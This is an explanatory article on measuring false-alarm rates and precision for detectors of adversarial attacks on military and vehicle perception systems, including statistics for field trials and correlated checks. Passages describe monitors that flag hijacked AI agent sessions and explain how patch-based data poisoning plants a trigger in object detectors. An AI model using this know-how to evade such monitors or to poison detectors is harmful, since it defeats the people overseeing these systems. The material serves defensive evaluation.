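The same method works for average precision, by recalculating precision at every threshold for the chosen base rate and then taking the average. For the simple program that Abbasi and colleagues tested, average precision is 0.52 if 10% of sessions are hijacked, 0.23 at 2%, and 0.16 at 1%. An earlier version of their study instead discarded attacks until the test set had the right share, which left so few that the margin of error at 2% was about two and a half times as wide.

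Arithmetic cannot correct for a test whose clean inputs are unlike those in the field. Calculating precision in the field with Bayes' theorem requires the false-positive rate on field inputs, but a test measures that rate only on its own inputs. Suppose the drone detector's 1% false-positive rate was measured on frames of open road and farmland. If a tenth of the clean frames in the field show markets with striped awnings, and the detector flags 10% of those and still flags 1% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is 1.9%. Precision falls from 0.26% to 0.14%.

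The change can be much larger. Abbasi and colleagues tested another detector, which read the sequence of tools an agent used. When they hid the tools' names so that every tool was unfamiliar, the share of innocent sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding every name is an extreme test, but a detector trained in one country and sent to another may also encounter much it has never seen.

Tests can also contain accidental clues that make detection too easy. In the same study, a program that read the full text of each record reached an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms. One of its clues was the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary training records but only 5% of attacked ones because of how the dataset's creators had generated the records. On records from a different source, the program did no better than chance.

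Singh and colleagues found a similar flaw in their collection of faces. In the 250 photographs and 250 artificial faces they checked, every photograph had one set of compression settings and every artificial face had another, so a program could have separated them from the settings alone. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, neither Quorum nor any of its component detectors did clearly better than chance. That test was small, and Singh and colleagues can't say whether the loss of the compression clue or the change in subject matter explains the result.

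Accidental clues are a particular danger when researchers add attacks to images by computer. Van Etten pasted his patches onto finished satellite images, so his program may have learned partly to recognise the pasting itself. A patch painted on a hangar roof would share the building's lighting, shadows and haze. AD² faced a comparable problem because Sahu and colleagues also added their attacks by computer, in this case to simulated images. Neither paper shows that its detector relied on such clues, but a near-perfect score is a good reason to look for them.

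If the attacks in a test were designed without regard to the detector, its detection rate may be much lower against an enemy who has studied it. The remedy for poor clean data is to record sensor data in the places where the detector will operate.

### The case for AUROC

When one class is rare, researchers often recommend average precision instead of AUROC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 424 papers that make or cite some version of this claim, which they question in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*.

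A good argument for AUROC is that it lets developers compare two detectors without the result depending on the proportion of attacks in the test set. An average precision of 0.9 on a test set with 80% attacks cannot be compared directly with 0.6 on one with 10%, but AUROCs from the two sets can be, at least if the inputs are similar. On this view, a measure of the detector should not depend on the base rate, which is a property of the battlefield.

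AUROC also ranks two detectors correctly for rare attacks when one catches more attacks than the other at every false-positive rate. At each rate, that detector has a higher likelihood ratio and therefore higher precision, whatever the base rate. Its AUROC must also be higher.

But often one detector is better at low false-positive rates and the other at high ones. AUROC weights all false-positive rates from 0 to 100% equally, while a detector of rare attacks can operate only at the very low end. Here are two invented detectors for the drones' 100 manipulated frames and 3.6 million clean ones.

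| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| How it scores the manipulated frames | 1% of clean frames score higher than each of them | 95% score above every clean frame, 5% below every clean frame |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| False alarms needed to catch 95 manipulated frames | About 36,000 | None |
| Average precision on a balanced test set of 2,000 frames | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average precision in the field | 0.001 | 0.95 |

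AUROC ranks detector A above detector B, even though A would be useless in the field and B would be excellent. Five frames that B would miss at any practical threshold greatly lower its AUROC. Average precision ranks B first even on the balanced test set, but the difference looks trivial until it is recalculated for the real base rate. Replacing AUROC with average precision therefore helps little if half the test set is still attacks.

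Detectors can have similar AUROCs but very different false-positive rates. Abbasi and colleagues ran a published monitoring program with two language models. On one set of records, the AUROCs were 0.930 and 0.934. Under the program's own rule for raising an alarm, the first version flagged 17.3% of innocent records and the second flagged 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, their precision would be 9.6% and 32%, though the second figure has a wide margin of error, from 20% to 59%. On another set of records, the second version had lower precision than the first, at 5.4% against 7.3%.

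This comparison is between two thresholds as well as two programs, so the first version might do better with a stricter threshold. However, somebody has to choose a threshold before the program can raise an alarm, and AUROC doesn't help with that choice. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) test their own detector, which protects programs built from many decision trees. On most datasets, they used 500 attacks among 3,000 examples and ranked the detector against other methods by AUROC. They acknowledge that setting a threshold may be difficult in practice and that it is unclear what level of performance would be acceptable in use. They also plot the detection rate against the share of normal examples that the detector does not flag, which is more useful than AUROC for choosing a threshold.

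AUROC is a fair measure of whether a detector's scores contain information about attacks, and a low value is a good reason to reject most detectors. But a high value is not enough to show that a detector would be useful against rare attacks, or more useful than one with a slightly lower value.

### What a paper should report

Abbasi and colleagues recommend keeping AUROC but adding average precision and precision at a fixed threshold, both calculated for stated base rates. They also want authors to describe the innocent examples behind every precision figure. For an attack detector in a perception system, a useful report would include:

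- the number of manipulated and clean inputs in the test set, and whether each is a frame, a tracked object or something else;
- the threshold, and how the developers chose it without using the test data;
- the detection rate for each kind of attack and the false-positive rate for each kind of clean input, with margins of error;
- precision at several base rates, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000;
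- AUROC, together with average precision recalculated for the same base rates.

The threshold should come from separate data because a detector may not behave as intended on new inputs. Abbasi and colleagues set their threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, but the detector that read sequences of tools caught only 68% of the attacks in the test.

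## Measuring the false-alarm rate in the field

Even a carefully reported false-positive rate describes only the clean inputs that the developers collected. To learn the rate over a particular valley in winter, somebody has to run the attack detector there and count its false alarms. A detector good enough to be useful raises so few false alarms that measuring the rate takes a very long trial, and somebody has to decide whether each alarm was false.

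### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the detector runs on ordinary missions and records its alarms without showing them to the operators. Visible alarms would distract them and could also distort the count, since an operator who turned the camera towards every suspicious roof would give the detector more suspicious roofs to check. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the threshold and the unit of decision, such as a frame or a tracked object.
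2. Run the detector silently on the kind of missions it is meant for, and keep the raw sensor data.
3. Investigate every alarm, and record what set it off and whether it was true, false or impossible to resolve.
4. Divide the number of false alarms by the number of clean units, and separately by the hours of operation.
5. Report both rates with an interval, the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count.

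If anyone changes the threshold or the software during the trial, the count has to start again. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists frequent configuration changes among the difficulties of generalising from a test. If testers keep the raw data, they can replay old flights through a new version of the detector. But developers must not tune the detector on the same recordings, or they will remove the false alarms that happen to be in them and leave those that would occur on other flights. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the rules for operational tests of military AI, requires an independent test set that developers never see.

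Analysts can investigate every alarm if they use fewer hours of data to measure high false-positive rates. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise 36,000 false alarms in the drones' 1,000 hours, and investigating them at 12 an hour would take 3,000 hours. Ten hours of data would be enough to measure a rate that high, since they would produce about 360 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the full 1,000 hours would produce about 36 false alarms, and analysts could spend a day on each.

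Erbacher complains that researchers typically report false positives without comment, and argues that they should study false positives as closely as detected attacks. Recording the causes of false alarms is useful even if the rate turns out to be poor. For example, if 30 of 36 false alarms come from one design of shipping container, engineers know what to fix.

Nobody knows the exact number of clean units in the fourth step, because the recordings may include attacks that raised no alarm. Erbacher suggests dividing by all units instead when the aim is to predict how many false alarms to expect. The difference is negligible if one frame in 36,000 is manipulated. On a test set in which 40% of the inputs are attacks, like one he cites, dividing by all units would understate the false-positive rate by 40%.

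### What a trial with no false alarms shows

Suppose a detector checks n clean units and raises no alarm. If its false-positive rate is f and its errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is 5% when f is about 3/n. A higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm in more than 95% of such trials, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the true rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The driving detector AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 600.

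Half of the drone detector's alarms would be true at a false-positive rate of 2.64 in 100,000. To show that the rate is below this, testers would have to run the detector on about 114,000 independent clean frames (3 / 0.0000264) without a false alarm. At one frame a second, that takes about 32 hours.

Such a test would fail many good detectors. A detector with an actual false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 is well within the limit, but it still has a 68% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 114,000 frames. A longer trial can allow a few false alarms and still give the same assurance.

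| False alarms allowed | Clean frames needed | Hours at one frame a second | Chance that a detector with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114,000 | 32 | 32% |
| 3 | 294,000 | 82 | 66% |
| 10 | 640,000 | 178 | 94% |

In every row, a detector whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. The extra hours make a good detector less likely to fail by chance. Testers must choose the row before the trial begins, because stopping as soon as the count looks favourable would make a bad detector more likely to pass.

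### Frames from the same scene

All these figures assume that errors in different frames are independent, but errors in successive video frames tend to occur together, as with the truck's striped tarpaulin. In the extreme case, the detector gives the same answer throughout a scene, so the whole scene counts as one piece of evidence. If a scene lasts 30 seconds, 114,000 scenes take about 950 hours, almost as long as the campaign in the drone example.

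The real requirement lies somewhere between 32 and 950 hours. Statisticians measure the dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors in the same scene are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For scenes of m frames, the number of frames needed grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 30 frames to a scene and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.9 and the trial takes about 120 hours; with a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 490 hours. Estimating the correlation requires a fair number of false alarms, so it can't be estimated from a trial that had none. In that case, the cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each scene once.

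Checking more frames per second hardly improves the estimate. At 55 frames a second, the detector would process 114,000 frames in 34 minutes, but those frames would cover only 34 minutes' worth of countryside. A drone that patrols the same road every day films the same roofs, so a hundred such flights may contain little more evidence than the first few. It is better to spread the flight hours over many places.

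### Counts above zero

Most trials will produce some false alarms, and the standard interval for the rate is then the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval. If the detector raises 12 false alarms on 100,000 independent clean units, the upper end of the interval is the rate at which the chance of 12 or fewer false alarms would be 2.5%, and the lower end is the rate at which the chance of 12 or more would be 2.5%. The interval runs from 6.2 to 21 per 100,000.

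At the drones' base rate and a detection rate of 95%, that range corresponds to a precision between 11% and 30%. A dozen false alarms are therefore enough to show that most alarms will be false, but too few to plan staffing closely. (With no false alarms, the same method gives an upper end of 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because it leaves 2.5% above the interval instead of 5%. A test report should state which it uses.)

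The exact interval is too narrow if false alarms come in clusters. In a hypothetical test, 20 five-hour flights record a total of 360,000 clean frames. Eighteen flights produce five false alarms each, and the other two pass over a fairground and produce 135 each. The total is 360 false alarms, a rate of 0.1%, and the exact interval runs from 0.090% to 0.111%.

One remedy is to resample by flight, a form of the bootstrap. A computer draws 20 flights at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall false-positive rate, doing this thousands of times. Some draws contain no fairground flight, and a few contain five or more. The middle 95% of the results run from 0.028% to 0.21%, an interval almost nine times as wide as the earlier one. The wider interval is more realistic because the next 20 flights might cross no fairgrounds or several.

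Resampling doesn't help if no flight produced a false alarm, because every draw then gives a rate of zero and testers have to go back to the rule of three. It would also have given a narrow, incorrect interval if all 20 flights had missed the fairground.

### Different rates in different conditions

Many things can change the false-alarm rate, including a fairground, snow, low sun, a new lens, a switch from daylight to thermal cameras, and civilian objects with bold patterns, such as sports courts, painted containers and advertising on lorries. Reporting only an average hides these differences.

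Tests of older sensors show how much terrain can affect false alarms. FRTR, a group of US federal agencies that work on cleaning up contaminated land, describes tests of REMIDS, a system that looks for unexploded ordnance on the ground. At Fort Rucker in Alabama, where the background was grass, the system could probably detect at least 90% of the ordnance from its spectral data alone, with very few false alarms. At Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the spectral data alone were not enough, and the system needed a minimum size for suspicious objects and a knowledgeable operator to go through the images.

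The overall false-positive rate is the average of the rates in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of clean inputs. The rates in this example are invented, and the precision in every row is calculated by assuming the drones' base rate and detection rate.

| Condition | Share of flying | False-positive rate | False alarms per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, clear weather | 60% | 0.01% | 0.36 | 21% |
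| Woodland | 25% | 0.04% | 1.4 | 6.2% |
| Melting snow | 10% | 0.2% | 7.2 | 1.3% |
| Towns | 5% | 1% | 36 | 0.26% |
| All flying | 100% | 0.086% | 3.1 | 3.0% |

Towns make up 5% of the flying time but produce 58% of the false alarms. If commanders move the drones to watch a town full time, the same detector will give operators 36 false alarms an hour instead of three. A planner who has only the average will expect about a twelfth of that workload. With the whole table, planners can recalculate the average for any mission by changing the shares of flying time.

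Measuring a separate false-alarm rate for each condition takes many more hours than measuring one average. Towns account for only 50 hours of a 1,000-hour trial, or 6,000 scenes of 30 seconds. Even if none of those scenes set off an alarm, testers could conclude only, by the rule of three, that the rate over towns was below 1 in 2,000. Testers can fly extra hours in rare and difficult conditions, then weight the results by how often real missions encounter them.

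Simulated images could supply some of the missing conditions, but they are a poor way to measure false alarms. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that real-world features missing from a simulation could cause failures, and that machine-learning models may respond to details that mean nothing to people. A designer who doesn't know that a certain kind of roofing sets off the detector has no reason to include it in the simulation.

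The table also goes out of date. Changes in the enemy's behaviour, the mission or the wider world can degrade a model. Engineers call this drift and look for it by comparing recent inputs with the test data. According to the guidebook, this comparison may require recording data that no mission otherwise needs.

### Attacks in supposedly clean data

A silent trial over a contested area has the right terrain and civilian traffic, but it may also record attacks that nobody recognises. In the drone example, the detector raises 95 true alarms in 1,000 hours. Suppose the reviewers mistake every patch for an odd paint job and count all 95 alarms as false. A detector that never raised a false alarm would then appear to have a false-positive rate of 95 in 3.6 million, or 2.64 in 100,000. At that rate, half the alarms in the drone example would be false.

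The same mistake matters little for a poor detector, because 95 more false alarms barely change a total of 36,000. It matters when the false-positive rate is near or below the base rate, as it must be for a detector whose alarms are usually true.

Unnoticed attacks do more damage if developers use the contaminated recordings to set the threshold. Suppose they want 1 frame in 100,000 to raise an alarm, or 36 of the 3.6 million frames. If the 100 manipulated frames have the highest scores, the developers will set the threshold too high for the detector to catch more than 36 of them. It will miss the other 64, even though they scored higher than every clean frame.

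Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake: one who hopes the detector works may see a patch in a blurred roof and count a false alarm as true. It helps to have two people judge each image separately, and to mix in frames that raised no alarm without telling them which are which. Some alarms will remain unresolved, and the fair course is to report the rate both with and without them counted as false. If 25 of 36 alarms were false, three were true and eight were unclear, the estimated rate is between 0.69 and 0.92 in 100,000, before allowing for chance.

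A trial flown at home, out of the enemy's reach, almost certainly yields data free of attacks, but it leaves out the terrain and civilian objects found abroad. An armed force that can afford trials in both places should run both. If the alarm rate is much higher abroad than over similar ground at home, either the surroundings differ in a way that affects the rate or the extra alarms should be rechecked as possible attacks.

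### Estimating rare errors from high scores

Because a direct count takes so long, testers may run a short trial and extrapolate. The detector gives every frame a score, so they can fit a curve to the scores of clean frames and estimate how often a clean frame would score above a very high threshold, even if none did in the trial.

The result depends on the shape of the curve's tail, where testers have little or no data. Suppose they assume a normal distribution (the bell curve) and set the threshold 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, which should give a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. If the scores actually follow a Laplace distribution, which has the same mean and standard deviation but a heavier tail, the real rate is about 1 in 830, or 120 times as many false alarms. The normal curve puts 2.3% of scores more than two standard deviations above the mean and the Laplace curve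 puts 3.0% there, so testers might not be able to tell the two apart in a short trial.

A Department of Defense guidebook gives a reason to expect heavy tails. In discussing models that predict numbers, it warns that machine-learning errors do not have the smooth tails of a normal distribution and that extreme outliers are not unusual, especially for inputs far from the centre of the training and test data.

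Extreme value theory offers a better method, which fits a curve only to the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that a score already above some high level u exceeds it by a further y is approximately

(1 + ξ × y / σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

If u is set so that the highest 1% of scores lie above it, a trial of 10,000 independent frames yields 100 high scores. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only one in a thousand such scores can exceed the threshold. If ξ is zero, that threshold is 6.9σ above u. If ξ is 0.2, the same threshold lets through 13 frames in 100,000 instead of one. Testers could easily mistake one case for the other, because the standard error of ξ is about 0.1 with 100 high scores. The method is still much better than assuming a bell curve, provided that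 testers report this uncertainty.

A curve fitted to trial scores cannot account for objects that never appeared in the trial. If the detector reacts strongly to fairgrounds and the drones have not flown over one, the scores from farmland will not reveal the problem. Extrapolation is useful for choosing a threshold to try, but confirming the false-alarm rate requires counting actual false alarms.

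### Why radar engineers can extrapolate

Radar engineers routinely design for false-alarm rates far lower than anyone could measure in a short trial. A radar divides the space it watches into cells by distance and direction, and declares a detection when the echo from a cell passes a threshold. The average time between false alarms is

1 / (false-alarm probability per cell × cells checked per second)

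For a radar that checks a million cells a second, the results are as follows.

| False-alarm probability per cell | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 second |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 seconds |
| 1 in 10 billion | 2.8 hours |

A false-positive rate of one in a million would be very good for an attack detector that checks one frame a second, but it would make this radar useless. The same formula gives one false alarm every 10.5 hours for the drone detector at a false-positive rate of 2.64 in 100,000.

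Radar engineers can choose such tiny probabilities because they know the shape of the noise distribution's tail from physics. In a simple receiver, the chance that the power of random noise exceeds T times its mean is e^(−T). A threshold of 13.8 times the mean gives a false-alarm probability of 1 in a million, and 23 times the mean gives 1 in 10 billion. The engineers only have to measure the mean, which takes moments.

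If the noise is on average 10% stronger than the engineers assumed, the second threshold produces about eight times as many false alarms. Many radars therefore estimate the noise continuously from neighbouring cells and adjust the threshold, a technique called constant false-alarm rate processing. Even then, echoes from waves, rain and hillsides often have heavier tails than receiver noise and cause extra false alarms.

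An attack detector's scores follow no comparable known distribution, because they depend on what is in the scene, such as roofs, tarpaulins and snow. The detector could still use a moving threshold by comparing each frame with recent frames from the same area. In radar, a second target in the neighbouring cells raises the threshold and can hide the first. A column of trucks carrying adversarial patches would cause the same problem for an attack detector, since each truck would make the others look normal.

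### False contacts in mine-hunting

Naval mine-hunting is closer to attack detection than radar noise is, because the false alarms come from real objects that look like mines. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reviews weapons tests and reports on them every year. It examined the Airborne Laser Mine Detection System (ALMDS), which searches for mines near the surface from a helicopter.

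The US Navy's requirements for ALMDS included a limit on false alarms called "False Classification Density", presumably the number of harmless objects the system may classify as mines in a given area of sea. DOT&E reported that a preliminary evaluation of test data indicated that ALMDS did not meet this limit. Analysis of a fiscal year 2012 assessment showed that it also missed the Navy's target for detecting mines over the required range of depths. According to DOT&E, both the many false contacts and the missed mines would increase the time a ship needed to finish clearing mines.

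This is a good precedent for attack detectors. The Navy set a limit on false alarms in advance, alongside the detection rate, and the testers linked the failure to its effect on the mission. Counting false alarms per unit area is sensible for a mine search because a commander needs to know how long clearing a channel will take. For surveillance drones, the equivalent would be false alarms per flight hour.

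DOT&E's review for the 2015 fiscal year also provides a model for reporting such a rate, although the events counted were equipment failures. The Remote Minehunting System, an unmanned vehicle towing a sonar, had 31 serious failures in 568.1 hours of operation, or one every 18.3 hours, with an 80% interval from 14.4 to 23.6 hours. The Navy required an average of at least 75 hours between failures. DOT&E gave the hours, the count and the interval for each test period and for the total. If the 31 events had been false alarms, the same calculation would apply, and a 95% interval would run from about 13 to 27 hours.

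The same review reports that helicopter crews used ALMDS to search for mines for only 33 hours during 132 days of technical evaluation in 2015, so a formal test may produce few hours of data. If an attack detector ran for 33 hours at one frame a second without a false alarm, the rule of three would just support a false-alarm rate below 2.64 in 100,000, provided every frame were independent. Counted in 30-second scenes, the same test would only show a rate below about 1 in 1,300. Running the detector silently on ordinary missions is probably the only affordable way to get the hundreds of hours required.

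Mine-hunters also have to consider whether test results will hold in a new place. Knifefish, an underwater drone, uses machine learning to classify objects in its sensor data after a mission. According to Defense Daily, DOT&E found that Knifefish was tested in areas similar to those where the developers had trained and tuned the classifier, so the office could not assess how well it would work in unfamiliar areas. Sorting real mines from other objects is still a problem. DOT&E's report on fiscal year 2025 lists post-mission analysis among the Navy's ongoing improvements, two years after the Navy declared a newer mine-hunting sonar operational.

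### What American test guidance asks for

The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 requires test plans to include "model metrics such as accuracy, precision, and recall" (recall is the detection rate). It doesn't require a false-positive rate, false alarms per hour or an assumed base rate. Testers are also to develop further metrics that suit the mission, so a program office could add all three.

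The manual says that test data should be "operationally representative" but does not mention the share of attacks, which affects precision. A program office could appear to comply by reporting the drone detector's 99% figure from a balanced test set. A test set with a realistic share of attacks would be impractically large. Requiring program offices to report the false-positive rate, with its uncertainty interval and a range of base rates, would avoid both problems.

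The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook comes closer. It gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. It also advises testers to ask the people who will use a system how much they value precision against recall. But its discussion of these metrics doesn't explain that precision changes with the base rate or call for measuring false alarms per hour.

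Other parts of the guidance don't mention the false-alarm rate but would help testers measure it. The manual requires tests under attack and timely detection of drift, and it extends testing into a system's time in service. In a September 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2025) recommends continuous and adversarial testing. Continuous testing could include a silent trial at little extra cost, since the missions take place anyway.

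### The shortage of military images

Researchers outside the armed forces have little to test on. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes work on data poisoning at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In this kind of attack, the attacker slips patched pictures with false labels into an object detector's training data. The detector learns to associate the patch with the wrong kind of object, and the attacker can later trigger the error by putting a printed copy of the patch on a tank or a building.

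AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a program that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, to search the training pictures for patches. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it reconstructs unfamiliar patches badly. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over every 25-by-25-pixel square in a 320-by-320-pixel picture and compares the highest average with a normal distribution fitted to the squares of clean pictures. It raises an alarm if that average exceeds a chosen percentile. Liezenga and colleagues recommend the 95th or higher.

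That percentile gives a false-positive rate for single squares, not for whole pictures, and a picture has room for 144 such squares side by side. If 5% of clean squares passed the threshold independently, 99.9% of clean pictures would contain at least one that did. The true share could be quite different, because neighbouring squares resemble each other and the fitted curve may not match the real errors. Measuring it would require counting the clean pictures that contain at least one square over the threshold.

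Liezenga and colleagues found no suitable collection of military pictures, so they assembled 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks from public sources. They acknowledge that the dataset is small, not very varied and somewhat unrealistic, with vehicles that fill too much of the frame. They tested AutoDetect on each test picture twice, once clean and once with a patch blended in by computer, and it reached an AUROC of 0.941 on the military pictures. Even if all 1,456 images had been clean and independent and had produced no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-positive rate under the rule of three would have been about 1 in 485, nearly 80 times the rate required for the drones.

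Liezenga and colleagues conclude that further evaluation of such attacks and defences depends on larger and more representative military datasets. Photographs of real military vehicles carrying printed patches are presumably even scarcer, because someone has to print the patches, attach them to the vehicles and film them from the air. This shortage mainly limits measurement of the detection rate. But measuring the false-positive rate requires only clean footage, and an air force records thousands of hours of it during routine operations.

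## How further evidence changes what an alarm means

If a field trial shows that most of an attack detector's alarms are false, and its engineers cannot improve it, operators can still gather more evidence about each alarm or run the detector only on footage that is more likely to contain an attack. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, either measure multiplies the odds of an attack by another likelihood ratio. That ratio is often much smaller than it appears, because new evidence tends to be wrong in the same cases as the old evidence.

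### A second check

In the drone example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, which brings them to about 1 to 379, a probability of 0.26%. Suppose a second program with the same detection and false-positive rates then examines every frame that raised an alarm. If its errors are independent of the detector's, an alarm from the second program multiplies the odds by 95 again, which brings them to about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

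Over 1,000 hours, the second check would cut false alarms from about 36,000 to 360 and keep 90 of the 95 true alarms. One analyst reviewing 12 alarms an hour could then get through them in 38 hours instead of 3,000.

Independence here means only that, among clean frames, a false alarm from one program does not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and that the same holds for detections among manipulated frames. The two programs will still agree more often than chance overall, because both respond to attacks.

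Now suppose the second program also flags half of the detector's false alarms. Its likelihood ratio for frames the detector has flagged is 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, so a second alarm raises the probability of an attack from 0.26% to only 0.5%. About 18,000 false alarms remain. Testing each program separately would not reveal this overlap, since the second program could still have a false-positive rate of 1% over all clean frames.

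Acting only when both programs agree also lets the enemy prevent the alarm by fooling either one. If a new pattern reduced the second program's detection rate to 20%, the pair could catch at most 20% of attacks, however good the original detector was. Acting when either program raises an alarm avoids this weakness, but if their errors are independent, this nearly doubles the false alarms and lowers precision to 0.14%.

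### Shared causes

A clean frame that sets off a false alarm is unusual because something in it looked manipulated, perhaps a striped tarpaulin or a painted container. A second program that looks for bold patterns on vehicles will probably react to the same object. Low sun or a dirty lens can also cause errors in both programs. The second check would be independent only if it flagged the detector's false alarms no more often than other clean frames.

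Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often image-recognition programs make mistakes on the same pictures. They used a correlation that is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two attack detectors with the same false-positive rate f and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both raise a false alarm on a clean frame is

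f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

If each program's false-alarm rate f is 1% and the correlation ρ between their false alarms is 0.5, both programs raise a false alarm together about 0.5% of the time, so the second repeats about half of the first one's false alarms. If their false alarms were independent, the figure would be 0.01%.

Pairs of small neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten letters from the same pictures had a correlation of 0.71. Training each network on different pictures lowered it to about 0.58, but changing the network's design or starting values made hardly any difference. The correlations were slightly higher on colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks not to repeat each other's mistakes, which brought the correlation below 0.3 but lowered average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. Special training could even bring the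 average correlation to zero, but again the individual networks performed worse.

In another experiment, each network received an image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a rough stand-in for different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25, even without special training. The table applies these correlations to the drone example, assuming the second program still catches 95% of the attacks the detector catches.

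| Correlation between false alarms | Where the figure comes from | False alarms left in 1,000 hours | Precision when both programs raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 360 | 20% |
| 0.01 | Invented | about 720 | 11% |
| 0.25 | Different views of a digit | about 9,300 | 1.0% |
| 0.58 | Same letters, different training pictures | about 21,000 | 0.43% |
| 0.71 | Same letters, same training pictures | about 26,000 | 0.35% |

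Even a correlation of 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues say is rare in nature, nearly halves the precision. With a correlation of ρ, the second program repeats at least a fraction ρ of the first one's false alarms, however low their shared false-positive rate. Its agreement can therefore multiply the odds of an attack by at most 0.95 / ρ, which is less than 4 at a correlation of 0.25.

These correlations are for recognition errors on simple pictures, by networks that were wrong much more often than 1% of the time. False alarms from attack detectors could be more or less correlated, though one result suggests more. When Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the pictures by how certain the networks were, the correlation was at least 0.99 for the most certain answers and between 0.23 and 0.45 for the least certain. A detector with a strict threshold raises an alarm only when its score is extreme,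 so its false alarms may resemble the confident mistakes. But networks make few confident mistakes, so the 0.99 figure is based on little data, and wrongly labelled pictures would produce the same pattern.

### Different sensors

Engineers often expect different sensors, such as a camera and a radar, to give independent evidence because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues favour combining sensors partly for this reason. They argue that a printed patch on a valuable target would not fool imaging radar.

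A program that looks for tampering in radar data will usually find nothing wrong with a car that carries a printed patch, so a rule requiring alarms from both sensors would miss the attack. Radar can still help by reporting a vehicle where the camera's object detector reports none. If this disagreement occurs in 80% of true alarms and 4% of false ones, it has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the probability of an attack from 0.26% to 5%.

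The 4% might be optimistic. A striped tarpaulin over a truck could set off the attack detector and also hide the truck from the object detector, while the radar still received a strong echo. The truck would then pass both tests for an attack, even though there was no attack and the radar had made no mistake.

Mine detection research has measured how combining sensors affects false alarms. *Mine detection performance by fusing ground-penetrating radars and metal detector* (2000) combines the two kinds of sensor by requiring them to agree, on the premise that "the false alarms are random". *Sensor fusion performance gain for buried mine/UXO detection* (Marble, Mancuso and colleagues, 2000) compared ways of combining a ground-penetrating radar, a metal detector and a magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields. A majority vote worked best, reducing false alarms by a factor of two to three with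 the detection rate held at 80%.

Three independent sensors with false-positive rates of 1% would have done much better, since a majority of them would be wrong on only about one clean spot in 3,400, a 34-fold reduction from a single sensor. The small gain could mean that the sensors shared their errors, but it could also mean that each had a high false-positive rate. If each were wrong on 15% of clean spots, a majority vote would reduce false alarms only about 2.5-fold, even if their errors were independent.

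Results from the field are somewhat better. Daniels's *Ground Penetrating Radar for Buried Landmine and IED Detection* reports that hand-held instruments combining radar with a metal detector reduced false alarms by up to 7 to 1 in live minefields, compared with a standard metal detector. A sevenfold reduction with no loss of detections would raise the drones' precision from 0.26% to 1.8%.

The ground is one possible shared cause. Takahashi, Preetz and Igel (2012) report in *The influence of soil properties on landmine detection* that the electrical and magnetic properties of soil correlate with the performance of mine-clearance sensors. A patch of difficult soil could therefore degrade two instruments at once, even if they work on different principles.

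Different sensors can also miss the same object. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an experimental Uber car with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) killed a woman walking with a bicycle. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her, so a majority vote would also have failed.

A limited search found no measurement of how often two attack detectors raise false alarms on the same clean inputs, whether they use one sensor or several. The nearest comparison is the mine detectors, but they look for buried metal and plastic, not deception. There is therefore little direct evidence that attack detectors' false alarms are independent, and the available comparisons mostly suggest that they are not.

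A check is more likely to be independent if it tests something different. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) describes how a man impersonating a Ferrari executive failed when his target asked about something only the real executive would know. An unusual voice or a bad connection might make a genuine caller sound artificial, but neither would make him forget the answer. If a vehicle's roof looks suspicious, the equivalent check might be a report from a soldier who can see the vehicle from the ground.

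### Measuring the overlap

The silent trial described earlier can measure this overlap if testers run both programs on the same footage. A short trial would be enough to tell independent errors from heavily shared ones. The drone detector would raise about 360 false alarms in ten hours of clean video. The second program would repeat three or four of them if its errors were independent, and about 180 if it shared half of the detector's errors.

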